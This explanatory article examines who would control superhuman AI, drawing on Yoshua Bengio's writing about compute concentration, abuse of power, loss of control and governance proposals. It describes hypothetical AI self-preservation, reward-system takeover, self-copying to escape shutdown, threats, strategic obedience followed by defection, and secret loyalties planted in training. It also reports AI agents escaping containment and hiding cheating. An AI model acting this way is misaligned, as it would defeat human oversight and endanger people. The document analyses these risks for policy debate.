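# Who Would Control Superhuman AI: Concentrated Power, Its Abuse and Its Loss

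## What controlling a superhuman AI means, and who is closest to it

Superhuman AI, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only match those experts. Nobody had built a superhuman AI by December 2026, but several large companies are trying to, and governments and researchers now argue over who should control it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks this debate still gets too little attention. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said companies might use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians might use it to strengthen their hold on power against their opponents.

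Companies do not agree on where AGI begins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Google DeepMind's, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Only OpenAI's definition requires AI to surpass humans, so the two firms could each announce AGI and mean rather different systems.

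### How developers train a model and run it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. At present these are large neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with Bengio as chair, describes pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

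Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of the work they want, let it attempt tasks, and reward the outputs they like while penalising the others. Human raters supply some of these rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer and give the reward automatically.

The finished model is a very large file of numbers. To use it, an operator loads the file onto chips and sends it a request, which engineers call inference. The operator can run many copies at once by loading the file onto many sets of chips. A copy with a web browser, a memory and control of a computer becomes an agent, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

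Training and inference use much the same stock of chips. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve about a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who has how much computing power. A company that finishes training a stronger model therefore already has the machines to run a great many copies of it.

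*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that many people expect leading projects to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. By comparison, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak.

Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it or switch it off, and everyone else needs the holder's permission. Some developers give up this control by publishing the weights, known as open weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. They cannot recall the weights afterwards, and new holders can remove the safeguards fairly easily and work unobserved. Where the weights stay secret, outsiders can partly get around the restriction through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the stronger model's answers. This is cheap and can transfer much of the stronger model's ability, but it needs a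 stronger model to imitate, so it cannot by itself produce a new leader.

Weights are useless without chips, and the supply of computing power, or compute, limits how many copies can work at once and how quickly a developer can train the next model. The training instructions matter because every copy has the same weights, so a preference that a few engineers instil in post-training will turn up in all of them. A human workforce of the same size would contain people who disagreed, and some who would refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

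### Four layers of control

Controlling an AI means deciding what to train it to do, who may use it, and for what purposes. In practice, different people make these decisions and can overrule one another.

Owners decide where a company's money and machines go. Meta needs its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, which is its core business. Yet Mark Zuckerberg promised researchers "industry-leading levels of compute" when he was recruiting for the company's new superintelligence lab (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

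The people who direct the training choose the data and the rewards, and they decide when work goes ahead. OpenAI's managers paused development of Astra, a then-unreleased model, while they put stricter security controls in place, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Outsiders can see little of what these people do. 80,000 Hours warns that insiders could one day use their control over training to give a model "secret loyalties". Such a model would appear to serve everyone while working for one person or a small group, and it would pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

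A company also decides who can use its model and how much of the model's ability each user gets, as Anthropic's releases in 2026 show. Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos model and let only a handful of organisations use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months later, in June, the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 shares its base model with Mythos 5, which drops the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and is available only to a small group of partners.

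Governments have legal authority over owners, developers and users. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, and Nvidia and AMD responded by designing chips to comply with the rules, including the H20 and the MI308X, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts among China's supply. A state could go much further. Stix and colleagues mention that frontier companies could merge with government projects or come under partial state control.

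### Abuse of power and loss of control

Abuse of power means that controllers use an obedient AI to dominate or harm others. Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its controllers did not choose and cannot correct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

Suppose a single AI model runs a country's military drones, and the president orders it to surround parliament and arrest the members. If the model obeys, the coup goes ahead without any soldier's consent, and if it refuses, there is no coup. Now suppose an honest president discovers that the model is diverting weapons for a purpose nobody gave it, and orders it to shut down. In this case the danger ends if the model obeys, and humans lose control only if it disobeys.

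Engineers could therefore completely solve one of these problems without solving the other. A perfectly obedient AI would never escape its controllers, but it would also be an ideal tool for a dictator. Training the AI to refuse unlawful orders offers some protection against a dictator, but its controllers must then accept that it will sometimes refuse them, and trust that it does so for the right reasons. A model with a secret loyalty to one executive is outside everyone else's control, but it belongs under abuse of power because a person chose its goal.

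### Who is closest in December 2026

The best AI systems outperform most experts at some kinds of work but remain weaker at others. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed independent multi-day projects and mathematics requiring new insight among the things AI could not do. That list soon became outdated, as AI agents now regularly complete programming work that would take a professional a full day or longer, and AI systems have settled mathematical questions open for decades. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model of that name as the company's most capable for technical work and especially strong in coding, finance and the sciences. OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

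Companies build over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Computing power gives a rough idea of which companies are best placed to build the next ones. Epoch AI estimated how much the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

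| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

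The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. The developer with the most chips also doesn't necessarily have the best model. The totals have grown since then. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

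These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculated from its records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. If a cloud company cut off such a developer, the developer would keep its model weights but have far fewer machines to run them on, and the cloud company would lose a very large customer.

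Google comes closest to combining the private layers of control in one firm. It owns a leading lab, DeepMind, and about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and customers can reach its models through its own cloud business. But Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's chips, and that the rest go to cloud customers and other Google products.

The United States is far ahead of other countries in AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) puts the share of all other countries at 18% for the period up to June 2026. American firms probably own some of that 18% too, since the big cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

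China cannot easily close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the median estimate, all of China had around two million H100 equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

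The gap in models looks smaller than the gap in chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. How long any such lead would last is disputed. China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI, so it does not lack researchers. Neither government has the whole supply chain within its borders, because a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind notable models.

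Comparisons of public models leave out some of what the leading companies have. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that a growing number might never be released. They call this internal deployment, where only the organisation that developed a system has access to it. Releases in 2026 fit part of that prediction. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to selected partners, and OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Both companies disclosed those restrictions, but outsiders have little information about models that a company uses only internally. Stanford HAI found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold even basic facts such as the size of the model and of its training data.

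## Bengio's argument and the scenarios in which everyone loses

A company that keeps its strongest model to itself keeps whatever advantage the model brings. Bengio expects that advantage to become enormous and thinks nobody should hold it alone. He has argued this in essays, testimony and speeches since 2023. Some parts of his argument are much better supported than others.

### From intelligence to power

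Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?* takes its title from a question Bengio asked at a summit in Montreal. He said that very few organisations and countries will be able to build AI systems because building them costs billions of dollars.

In a paper for the Aspen Institute, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Bengio explains how intelligence can give people power. Somebody has to choose the questions an AI answers and the goals it achieves. With a superhuman AI, that person could command better scientific, psychological and planning abilities than any other human organisation, and use them to gain still more power. An executive might ask how to bankrupt a competitor, or a president how to split the opposition.

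This step of the argument depends heavily on how far ahead the first superhuman AI would be. Bengio expects automated AI research to create the lead. A lab whose AI matched its best researchers could put hundreds of thousands of copies to work on the next model. He reports that some experts think this could take the lab from AGI to superhuman AI within a few months to a few years, though he adds that nobody can guarantee it will happen. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he was most concerned that a new algorithm might suddenly put one system far above all others. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands". If several labs instead reached the same level within weeks of each other, each would still face equally capable rivals, and this step would be much weaker.

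His next premise, in the Aspen paper, is that modern democracy grew out of communication technologies, from postal systems and newspapers to fax machines. Where people can communicate and organise, no single person can easily defeat a majority of them. Whoever controls the first superhuman AI could end that balance, because they might not need the soldiers and officials on whom rulers have always depended, and might persuade people so well that they never organise. Bengio cites an experiment as early evidence of such persuasion. GPT-4, given access to a person's Facebook page, was substantially better than humans at changing that person's opinions in a text conversation.

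The premise is too simple as an account of history. Dictators have ruled unwilling majorities for decades, including in countries with newspapers and telephones, by keeping people from organising. This took large numbers of informers, censors and police. Bengio's wording allows for this, because he refers only to a majority that can communicate and coordinate. AI could do the informers' work cheaply. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he lists camera surveillance, monitoring of online discussion, AI-driven policing and military weapons as tools governments could use to strengthen their hold on power. None of these requires superhuman AI, so the balance could weaken well before anyone builds it.

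Finally, somebody has to want the power, and Bengio thinks the temptation will be strong for some people, who may justify themselves by saying that an opponent would otherwise seize it first. Whoever controlled the first superhuman AI might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building another. He concludes that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse such a system.

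### Two problems and four outcomes

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio separates two problems. The control problem is the technical problem of making an AI behave as its developers intend, which includes giving it the intended goals (alignment). The coordination problem, or "the politics of AI", is how to stop any person, company or state from abusing AI and prevent accidental loss of control anywhere on the planet. His remarks on the possible combinations fit into a table.

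| | Coordination problem solved | Coordination problem unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem solved | A good chance that humanity benefits immensely, through better health, a better environment and better economic prospects for most people | Controllers have an obedient AI and nothing prevents its abuse: companies co-opt governments, governments oppress their people, and states dominate other states |
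| Control problem unsolved | Everyone refrains from experiments that might create an uncontrollable AI, so humanity avoids the catastrophe but must wait for the benefits | The present course: a race without adequate methods or institutions, which risks both catastrophic misuse and loss of control |

In the surprising cell, people coordinate perfectly but cannot control a superhuman AI. Bengio says that solving the control problem "would not be an absolute necessity" in that case, because everyone could refrain from building one. This is true almost by definition, since the risk of losing control arises only if someone builds the AI.

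In practice, people would first have to agree on which experiments to avoid. In the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to the US Senate, Bengio concedes that we often do not know an advanced AI's properties before someone builds it. He suggests using computing power as a rough indicator. Governments that relied on it would have to forbid some harmless training runs or allow some dangerous ones. They would also have to maintain the restrictions until the control problem was solved, even as training became cheaper. Bengio admits in the 2024 essay that controls on chips could fail if someone reduced the computing power needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

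Perfect coordination would prevent a catastrophe even if nobody solved the control problem. A perfect method of control would not be enough by itself, because people could still abuse the AI and a hurried competitor could ignore the method if it took too long. Bengio told the Senate that every developer would have to adopt the precautions once they existed.

He doesn't expect perfect coordination either, since billions of people have their own aims. If a reckless project goes ahead anyway, it matters a great deal whether anyone knows how to build a safe AI that could help with the defence, so he works on both problems.

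### Why the two dangers feed each other

A race between developers makes both abuse and loss of control more likely. Every month a developer spends on safety gives competitors time to catch up, and whoever wins has power nobody else can match. Bengio told the Senate that competition could also cause a slower loss of control. Companies and armies might hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, and stop checking the results because checking takes time and money.

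The remedies also conflict. In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio estimates that cutting access to dangerous AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the probability of catastrophe by almost as much. If a million people each had a small independent chance of causing a disaster, cutting their number to a thousand would remove nearly all of the risk. But each of the remaining thousand would have far more power over everyone else. Bengio warned in his essay of the same year that licensing rules and limits on open release could leave the heads of a few labs with dangerously excessive power.

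In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that open-weight models help share power, but that it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them. He proposes a network of independent non-profit labs in several democracies to try to avoid both concentrated power and misuse.

### Autocrats and their mistakes

Bengio's link between dictatorship and loss of control is more original, and also easier to dispute. In the 2023 essay, he argues that authoritarian regimes make unreliable decisions because nobody checks the ruler's beliefs, and that they care more about their own power than about risks to the population. He therefore expects them to handle powerful AI less safely than democracies would.

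He explains the first fault with an analogy from machine learning. In maximum-likelihood training, an algorithm searches for the one setting of a model's parameters, written θ, that makes the observed data most probable. The model then makes all its predictions with that setting, θ*:

θ* = the θ that maximises p(data | θ)

A Bayesian learner keeps every plausible setting. It works out how probable each one is in light of the data, and then averages their predictions using those probabilities as weights:

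p(outcome | data) = Σ p(outcome | θ) × p(θ | data)

Suppose a government must decide whether to switch on a new AI, and its advisers have two theories. One is that the AI is safe, and the other is that it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The test results had a probability of 0.6 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second. A ruler who reasons by maximum likelihood adopts the theory that best fits the results and sees no risk. A Bayesian who began by thinking the theories equally likely gives the dangerous one a probability of 40% after the tests, and so puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

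Bengio compares a dictator to the first decision-maker and a democracy, which weighs many interpretations, to the second. He applies the same idea in his technical work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), LawZero plans to build an AI that would give the probability that an answer is correct, whereas current systems typically give a definite answer.

The mathematical half of Bengio's analogy holds in the case he needs it for. Averaging theories and picking the best-fitting one usually give similar results when there is a lot of data, but nobody has a lot of data on catastrophes caused by superhuman AI. He offers no evidence for the political half. An election produces one winner and discards the losing programmes, which looks more like picking the best-fitting theory than like averaging. Voters who follow the same news also tend to make the same mistakes,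 so counting more of them adds less information than it seems to. A dictator can hire advisers who disagree with him, although they may be too frightened to say so.

Events in 2026 also count against a simple contrast between democracies and other regimes. The developers closest to superhuman AI are American companies, and Bengio accuses the leading ones of taking reckless risks. In September the elected US president dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio could reply that companies are not democracies, and that a chief executive can start a training run without asking voters. If so, having developers based in a democracy offers little protection unless the state supervises them.

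Bengio's 2024 version of the argument is better because it rests on correction and leaves out the averaging of opinions. In the Aspen paper, he says that totalitarian regimes lack good self-correcting mechanisms and might therefore unintentionally let a rogue AI emerge. Courts, journalists and opposition parties expose mistakes that leaders would like to hide, but mostly after the mistakes have been made. If the first serious loss of control were irreversible, only checks that worked beforehand would help, such as a regulator with the authority to stop a training run, and democracies don't automatically have such a regulator.

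The second fault, selfishness, has mixed effects. A dictator who puts his own power first will readily use AI against his opponents, but he also has a selfish reason to be careful, because an AI that escaped his control would threaten that power. Whether he is careful probably depends on whether he fears the AI more than he fears his rivals. Overall, Bengio gives good grounds for expecting autocrats to abuse AI, but weaker grounds for expecting them to lose control of it more often than a hurried American company would.

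### How everyone could lose

Bengio ends the Aspen paper by calling the contest for AGI "a race where everyone could lose". He describes in detail one way this could happen. Two others follow from what he says, though he doesn't spell them out.

In the detailed scenario, commercial or military pressure leads a developer to build a superhuman AI before anyone knows how to control it, and the AI acquires the goal of preserving itself. Somebody might give it this goal deliberately, since a few people would like to see AI replace humanity. The goal could also arise by accident, because an AI cannot complete any task once it is switched off. A capable AI trained with rewards might also take over the system that hands them out, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking that system back.

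Next, the AI copies itself to poorly secured computers around the world, so that no single operator can shut it down. It uses persuasion, threats and cyberattacks to get people to act in its favour. While it depends on humans for electricity and hardware, it has a reason to keep them alive. Once robots can supply these, Bengio thinks the AI would gain from eliminating humans, perhaps with a new virus. Human attackers rarely use biological weapons because the disease could spread back to them, but Bengio notes in the 2024 essay that an AI would not face this risk. By then every country would lose, including the one that built the AI and any that had stayed out of the race, because "a rogue ASI would not respect any border".

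His 2023 FAQ includes a formula for estimating the danger from rogue AI. It uses four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately orders such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences prevent a catastrophe even though B or C has happened.

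The probability of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If the four probabilities are 50%, 20%, 30% and 70%, the result is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.3, or about 7%. Raising D, the figure for defences, to 95% lowers the result to about 1%. The result is very sensitive to D, and there is little evidence about how well existing defences would work against a superhuman attacker. The formula also treats B and C as independent. If people were careless enough to allow one, they would probably allow the other, and that overlap would make the total somewhat lower.

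Bengio asks experts to fill in their own estimates. He also cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He considers such figures an important signal but not enough to drive policy on their own. Since then, some of the scenario's early steps have happened. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the platform Hugging Face without authorisation. The scenario can reach its end only if an AI can survive without human help, and nobody has yet seen an AI that could.

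A ruler could also lose after a successful coup. Suppose he uses an AI to discredit his opponents, watch the population and disable every other lab that might build an equally powerful system. To protect his position, he closes newspapers, replaces judges and dismisses researchers who raise doubts about the AI. He trusts people less and less, so he gives the AI command of the police and then the army. If the AI's goals contain a flaw, the people who could have found it are gone, and those who remain are afraid to report it.

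Bengio says in the 2024 essay that deals between people or countries work only when neither side is sufficiently certain of defeating the other. A ruler whose army consists of the AI could not make such a deal with it, since he would have nothing to threaten it with. He may also hesitate to switch it off while he still can, because doing so would end his own rule.

This scenario requires an AI that obeys during the coup and disobeys later. An AI with its own goals might do this, obeying only for as long as obedience brought it more control. In that case, its obedience during the coup would give the ruler little evidence about whether it would obey afterward. But the ruler's engineers might also have solved the control problem, and then the AI would keep obeying.

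War is the remaining possibility. Bengio writes that many people in the West want to accelerate because advanced AI might provide weapons for a first strike, and that China fears the same thing from the United States. He stops there, but it isn't hard to continue. Imagine a nuclear state that has fallen behind and believes its rival's AI will soon be able to disable its missiles. If it waits, it may have to accept whatever the rival demands. If it attacks the rival's data centres now, it can still defend itself. Attacking will look better to its leaders whenever

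cost of war now < probability that the rival comes to dominate × cost of living under its domination

They could misjudge that probability and attack anyway. The leading state can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to hide its progress and hurry.

The commentary *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* likewise predicts that if a state tries to seize AI supremacy, its rivals will sabotage the attempt preventively. Sabotage can stay limited, and the threat of it might even deter the leading state from trying. Everyone loses only if the conflict escalates, most plausibly to the use of nuclear weapons. There is less evidence for this scenario than for loss of control, since it rests on reasoning about what frightened governments would do.

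### The ruler who keeps control

Everyone would lose if a rogue AI eliminated humanity, and nearly everyone would lose in a nuclear war. But "everyone" is too strong if the AI stays obedient, because the dictator who controls it wins. He might also keep power longer than earlier dictators, since his AI enforcers would not defect. Bengio implies as much in the Aspen paper, where he writes that superhuman AI could "tip the balance in favor of a few" while greatly harming many others.

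The exception matters because Bengio wants rivals to cooperate out of shared fear. In the 2024 essay he names a common interest, avoiding extinction, as one condition for a successful treaty. A leader who trusts his engineers to keep control shares that interest less, because he sees a prize he could win. Bengio himself worries that leaders will take a rival's supremacy more seriously than loss of control, since centuries of war have made that danger familiar and loss of control still seems speculative.

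Progress on the control problem could therefore make the race worse. If a lab found a reliable way to control superhuman AI before any agreement existed, leaders would lose one of their main reasons to hold back. The world would move to the upper right cell of the table, where somebody wins and most people lose.

The argument is stronger for ordinary citizens because it doesn't depend on the AI escaping. Very few of them would control the AI, so they could lose their political power whether or not it obeyed. A defensible version of Bengio's slogan would be that nearly everyone loses.

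### How his position changed

Bengio came to these views late. In an open letter that Transformer published in October 2026, he admits that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT changed his mind and, according to the 2023 FAQ, cut his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

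Bengio signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, and two months later he described the companies' race as "a vicious circle", Fortune (2023) reported. His writing that year dealt first with machines that escape control. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* opens with scientists' disagreement over whether that could happen. By September he had tied the question to democracy, warning in his essay on catastrophic risk that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. Most of the essay still concerned rogue AI and how a group of democracies could defend against it.

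In his Senate statement of December 2023, Bengio described two "core challenges", one technical and one political. He called them control and coordination in his 2024 essay. In the Aspen paper that October, he grouped the dangers into four threats to security: adversaries armed with AI, manipulation of democratic processes, the power of whoever controls the first superhuman AI, and rogue AI. He warned that addressing one threat and neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake.

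In 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, Bengio listed only large-scale malicious use and loss of control under "potentially catastrophic events", leaving out concentrated power. That December, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) made concentrated power one of three new categories of catastrophic risk, alongside destructive chaos caused by weak actors and the loss of control to rogue AIs. This division improves on the two problems of 2024 because it separates a terrorist using someone else's model from a government with the world's best model. The terrorist benefits mainly from open weights and the government mainly from secrecy.

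When Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, he named the same three threats, but with more certainty. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* calls the contest "a race where everyone loses", whereas the 2024 paper had said that everyone could lose. In 2023 he had told senators that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but in 2026 he could point to AI agents that had escaped containment, attacked other computers and altered their answers to hide cheating. These incidents strengthen the case on loss of control but add little support for his claims about concentrated power, which still rest mostly on argument.

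Bengio's audience had also widened. In 2023 he wanted a group of democracies to develop defensive AI together, and in 2024 he described competition with China as "a tragic dilemma" for people who, like him, prefer democratic institutions. He told the Security Council that no company or country should develop an AI that could cause large-scale harm. Two weeks later, in the open letter, he rejected the claim that the United States must get there before China, and each American company's claim that it must get there before the others. He wrote that none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

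He has meanwhile become more hopeful about the technical problem. He writes in the letter that he has "never been more confident" that a path exists to AI that stays under human control. He also has more at stake in that path than he did in 2023. When he wrote the letter, Canada and Germany had just awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars), and he was trying to use the letter to recruit researchers from the frontier companies.

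## The political conditions Bengio sets, and the stricter call for a ban

Knowing how to control superhuman AI reliably would not settle whose orders it should follow. Bengio answers that question with political conditions he has proposed piecemeal since 2023. Some mainly guard against abuse of power and others against loss of control, and they are not always compatible.

### Who may decide

Bengio's central condition is that no single person, company or government can use the AI for its own benefit. In the Aspen paper, he extends this to a self-coup, in which a leader who took office legally uses the office to abolish the limits on their power. Winning an election would therefore not entitle a president to sole command of a superhuman AI.

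In *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure*, Bengio had already considered who might own powerful AI. He wrote the article in late 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back. He argues that companies neglect harm to outsiders, as oil and gas firms did with the climate. A non-profit may have to give way to its investors, which is how he read the events at OpenAI. A government that nationalised the labs could use their AI for war or repression. He concludes that a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community should share the oversight, so that if one fails, the others do not fail with it.

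In the Aspen paper, Bengio says that governments need substantial visibility and control over frontier AI. He considers partnerships in which companies do the most advanced work under a "secured governmental umbrella" and sell safe spin-offs. Such a partnership would make the weights harder to steal and let the state stop a reckless firm, but it would also bring the most capable AI within reach of the country's leader, the person best placed to attempt a self-coup. Bengio wants multilateral governance on top of national control, but he admits that the necessary legal changes could take years. If the partnership came first, the country would have the concentration of power he wants to prevent until those changes were made.

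### Proof, licences and insurance

Bengio told the Security Council that developers should have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe, both before training it and before deploying it. This condition is mainly a defence against loss of control. A check only before release would come too late if the model had escaped during testing or its developer was already using it internally.

Before training there is no model to test, so the experts would have to judge a plan. They could ask how much larger the new model would be than the last one, how the last one behaved, and who has the authority to stop the training run. This should work tolerably well when each model is a small step beyond the last, but it would work badly for the sudden algorithmic leap that worried Bengio in 2023.

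Bengio wrote in his 2024 essay that nobody could offer a satisfying method for controlling even the general-purpose systems of the time. If that is still true, an honest panel that applied the condition literally would refuse every application to build a superhuman AI, which would amount to a ban until the science improves.

He also wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A regulator could then revoke the licence of a developer that hides a bad test result. Licensing would also help careful firms. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* quotes Bengio's argument that without government rules, even well-meaning business leaders lose ground to "people with less ethics".

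But a large company can afford lawyers and safety auditors more easily than a university or a start-up can. Strict licensing might leave only three or four developers and give them legal protection from newcomers. Bengio conceded in 2023 that licensing could concentrate power in this way, and he responded by insisting that the remaining labs be governed in the public interest. Licensing therefore depends on his other conditions, because without outside control of the licence holders, it would reduce the danger from careless developers but give the licensed ones more power.

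Developers would also have to report every security incident, using a common definition. If an AI escaped at one company, the others could then look for the same fault. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator in October 2026. Their letter also asked for AI breaches to be made public. The duty to report matters most for incidents inside a company, because outsiders have no other way of discovering them, but those are also the easiest to conceal.

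Compulsory liability insurance would give AI developers a financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose an insurer estimates that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year, and the premium has to cover at least that much. A developer who halves the risk should pay less, so safety work saves money before anything has gone wrong. Bengio describes catastrophic AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Insurance would shift part of that cost back to the developer.

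Insurance premiums cannot reflect all the damage AI might do. An insurer can lose no more than everything it owns, so it has little reason to charge for damage beyond that point, and nobody could collect after human extinction. Even in nuclear energy, one of the industries Bengio cites as a model, American law caps what operators must pay after an accident. Insurance suits mid-sized disasters, such as the shutdown of a banking system, which Bengio mentioned as a serious possibility short of extinction in an AFP interview carried by The Korea Times. It would do almost nothing to restrain a government that abused its own AI.

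### Outsiders on the board and at the table

In the 2024 essay, Bengio suggests that governments could force AI companies to give board seats to civil society, independent scientists and the international community. Outside directors would see a dangerous project while it was still a proposal, and they would have less to gain from approving it. They might also notice an executive who was training a model to serve himself. Bengio would also let trustworthy researchers examine the code, with technical barriers to stop them from copying it.

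OpenAI's crisis showed how little power a board seat may give. The directors had a public mission and the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but when they did so, staff and investors forced them to reverse the decision within days. Directors who represented the public would need a veto over training runs and protection from being removed by shareholders for using it.

Safety in the long run requires every country to take part, since a dangerous project could move to any country that stayed outside. Bengio says a treaty must give poorer countries a reason to sign by forbidding the use of AI for domination, including economic domination, and by sharing AI's scientific and economic benefits worldwide. States that build frontier AI would then have less freedom to dominate those that do not, and there would be fewer places where someone could build a rogue AI unobserved.

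However, the timing favours the rich countries. The others would immediately give up their freedom to build superhuman AI but receive most of the benefits later, from states that might by then be too strong for anyone to hold them to their promises. Early transfers would make the bargain more believable, because a country can more easily stop future payments than take back medicines, data centres and trained engineers.

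Bengio sums up this side of his programme by calling advanced AI a global public good, and says in his 2025 slides that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage it. Economists normally use "public good" for something nobody can keep from others, such as clean air. Protection from a rogue AI fits that definition, but the AI itself doesn't, because whoever holds the weights can refuse access. Its benefits will therefore spread only as far as someone obliges the holder to share them.

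### A network of public laboratories

Bengio does not expect all these rules to hold everywhere. In his *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* (2023), he asks whether humanity should have "a plan B" in case regulation fails. His plan is for a group of democracies to fund several independent, non-profit laboratories.

The labs would have one mission, to defend humanity against rogue AI. Bengio thinks that defending against an AI smarter than humans would take other AI that is also smarter than humans, so the labs would have to build very capable AI themselves. Their rules would forbid them to use it for military or economic dominance. A multilateral umbrella body could pool their computing power and part of their funding, and would set safety standards for all of them. It would also coordinate with a second body that represented every country, including the autocracies.

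The labs would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods and any advances in capability secret, since an attacker who read about a defence could design a way around it. They would pass on safe applications, in medicine for example, to universities and companies. The security agencies of the member countries would help put the defences in place.

Bengio wants more than one lab, mainly because any single lab or country might fail. Computer viruses also cross borders, so many governments may need to deploy a defence against them. Research tends to go faster, too, when separate groups try different ideas and exchange results, and he notes that a few such labs produced the early advances in deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

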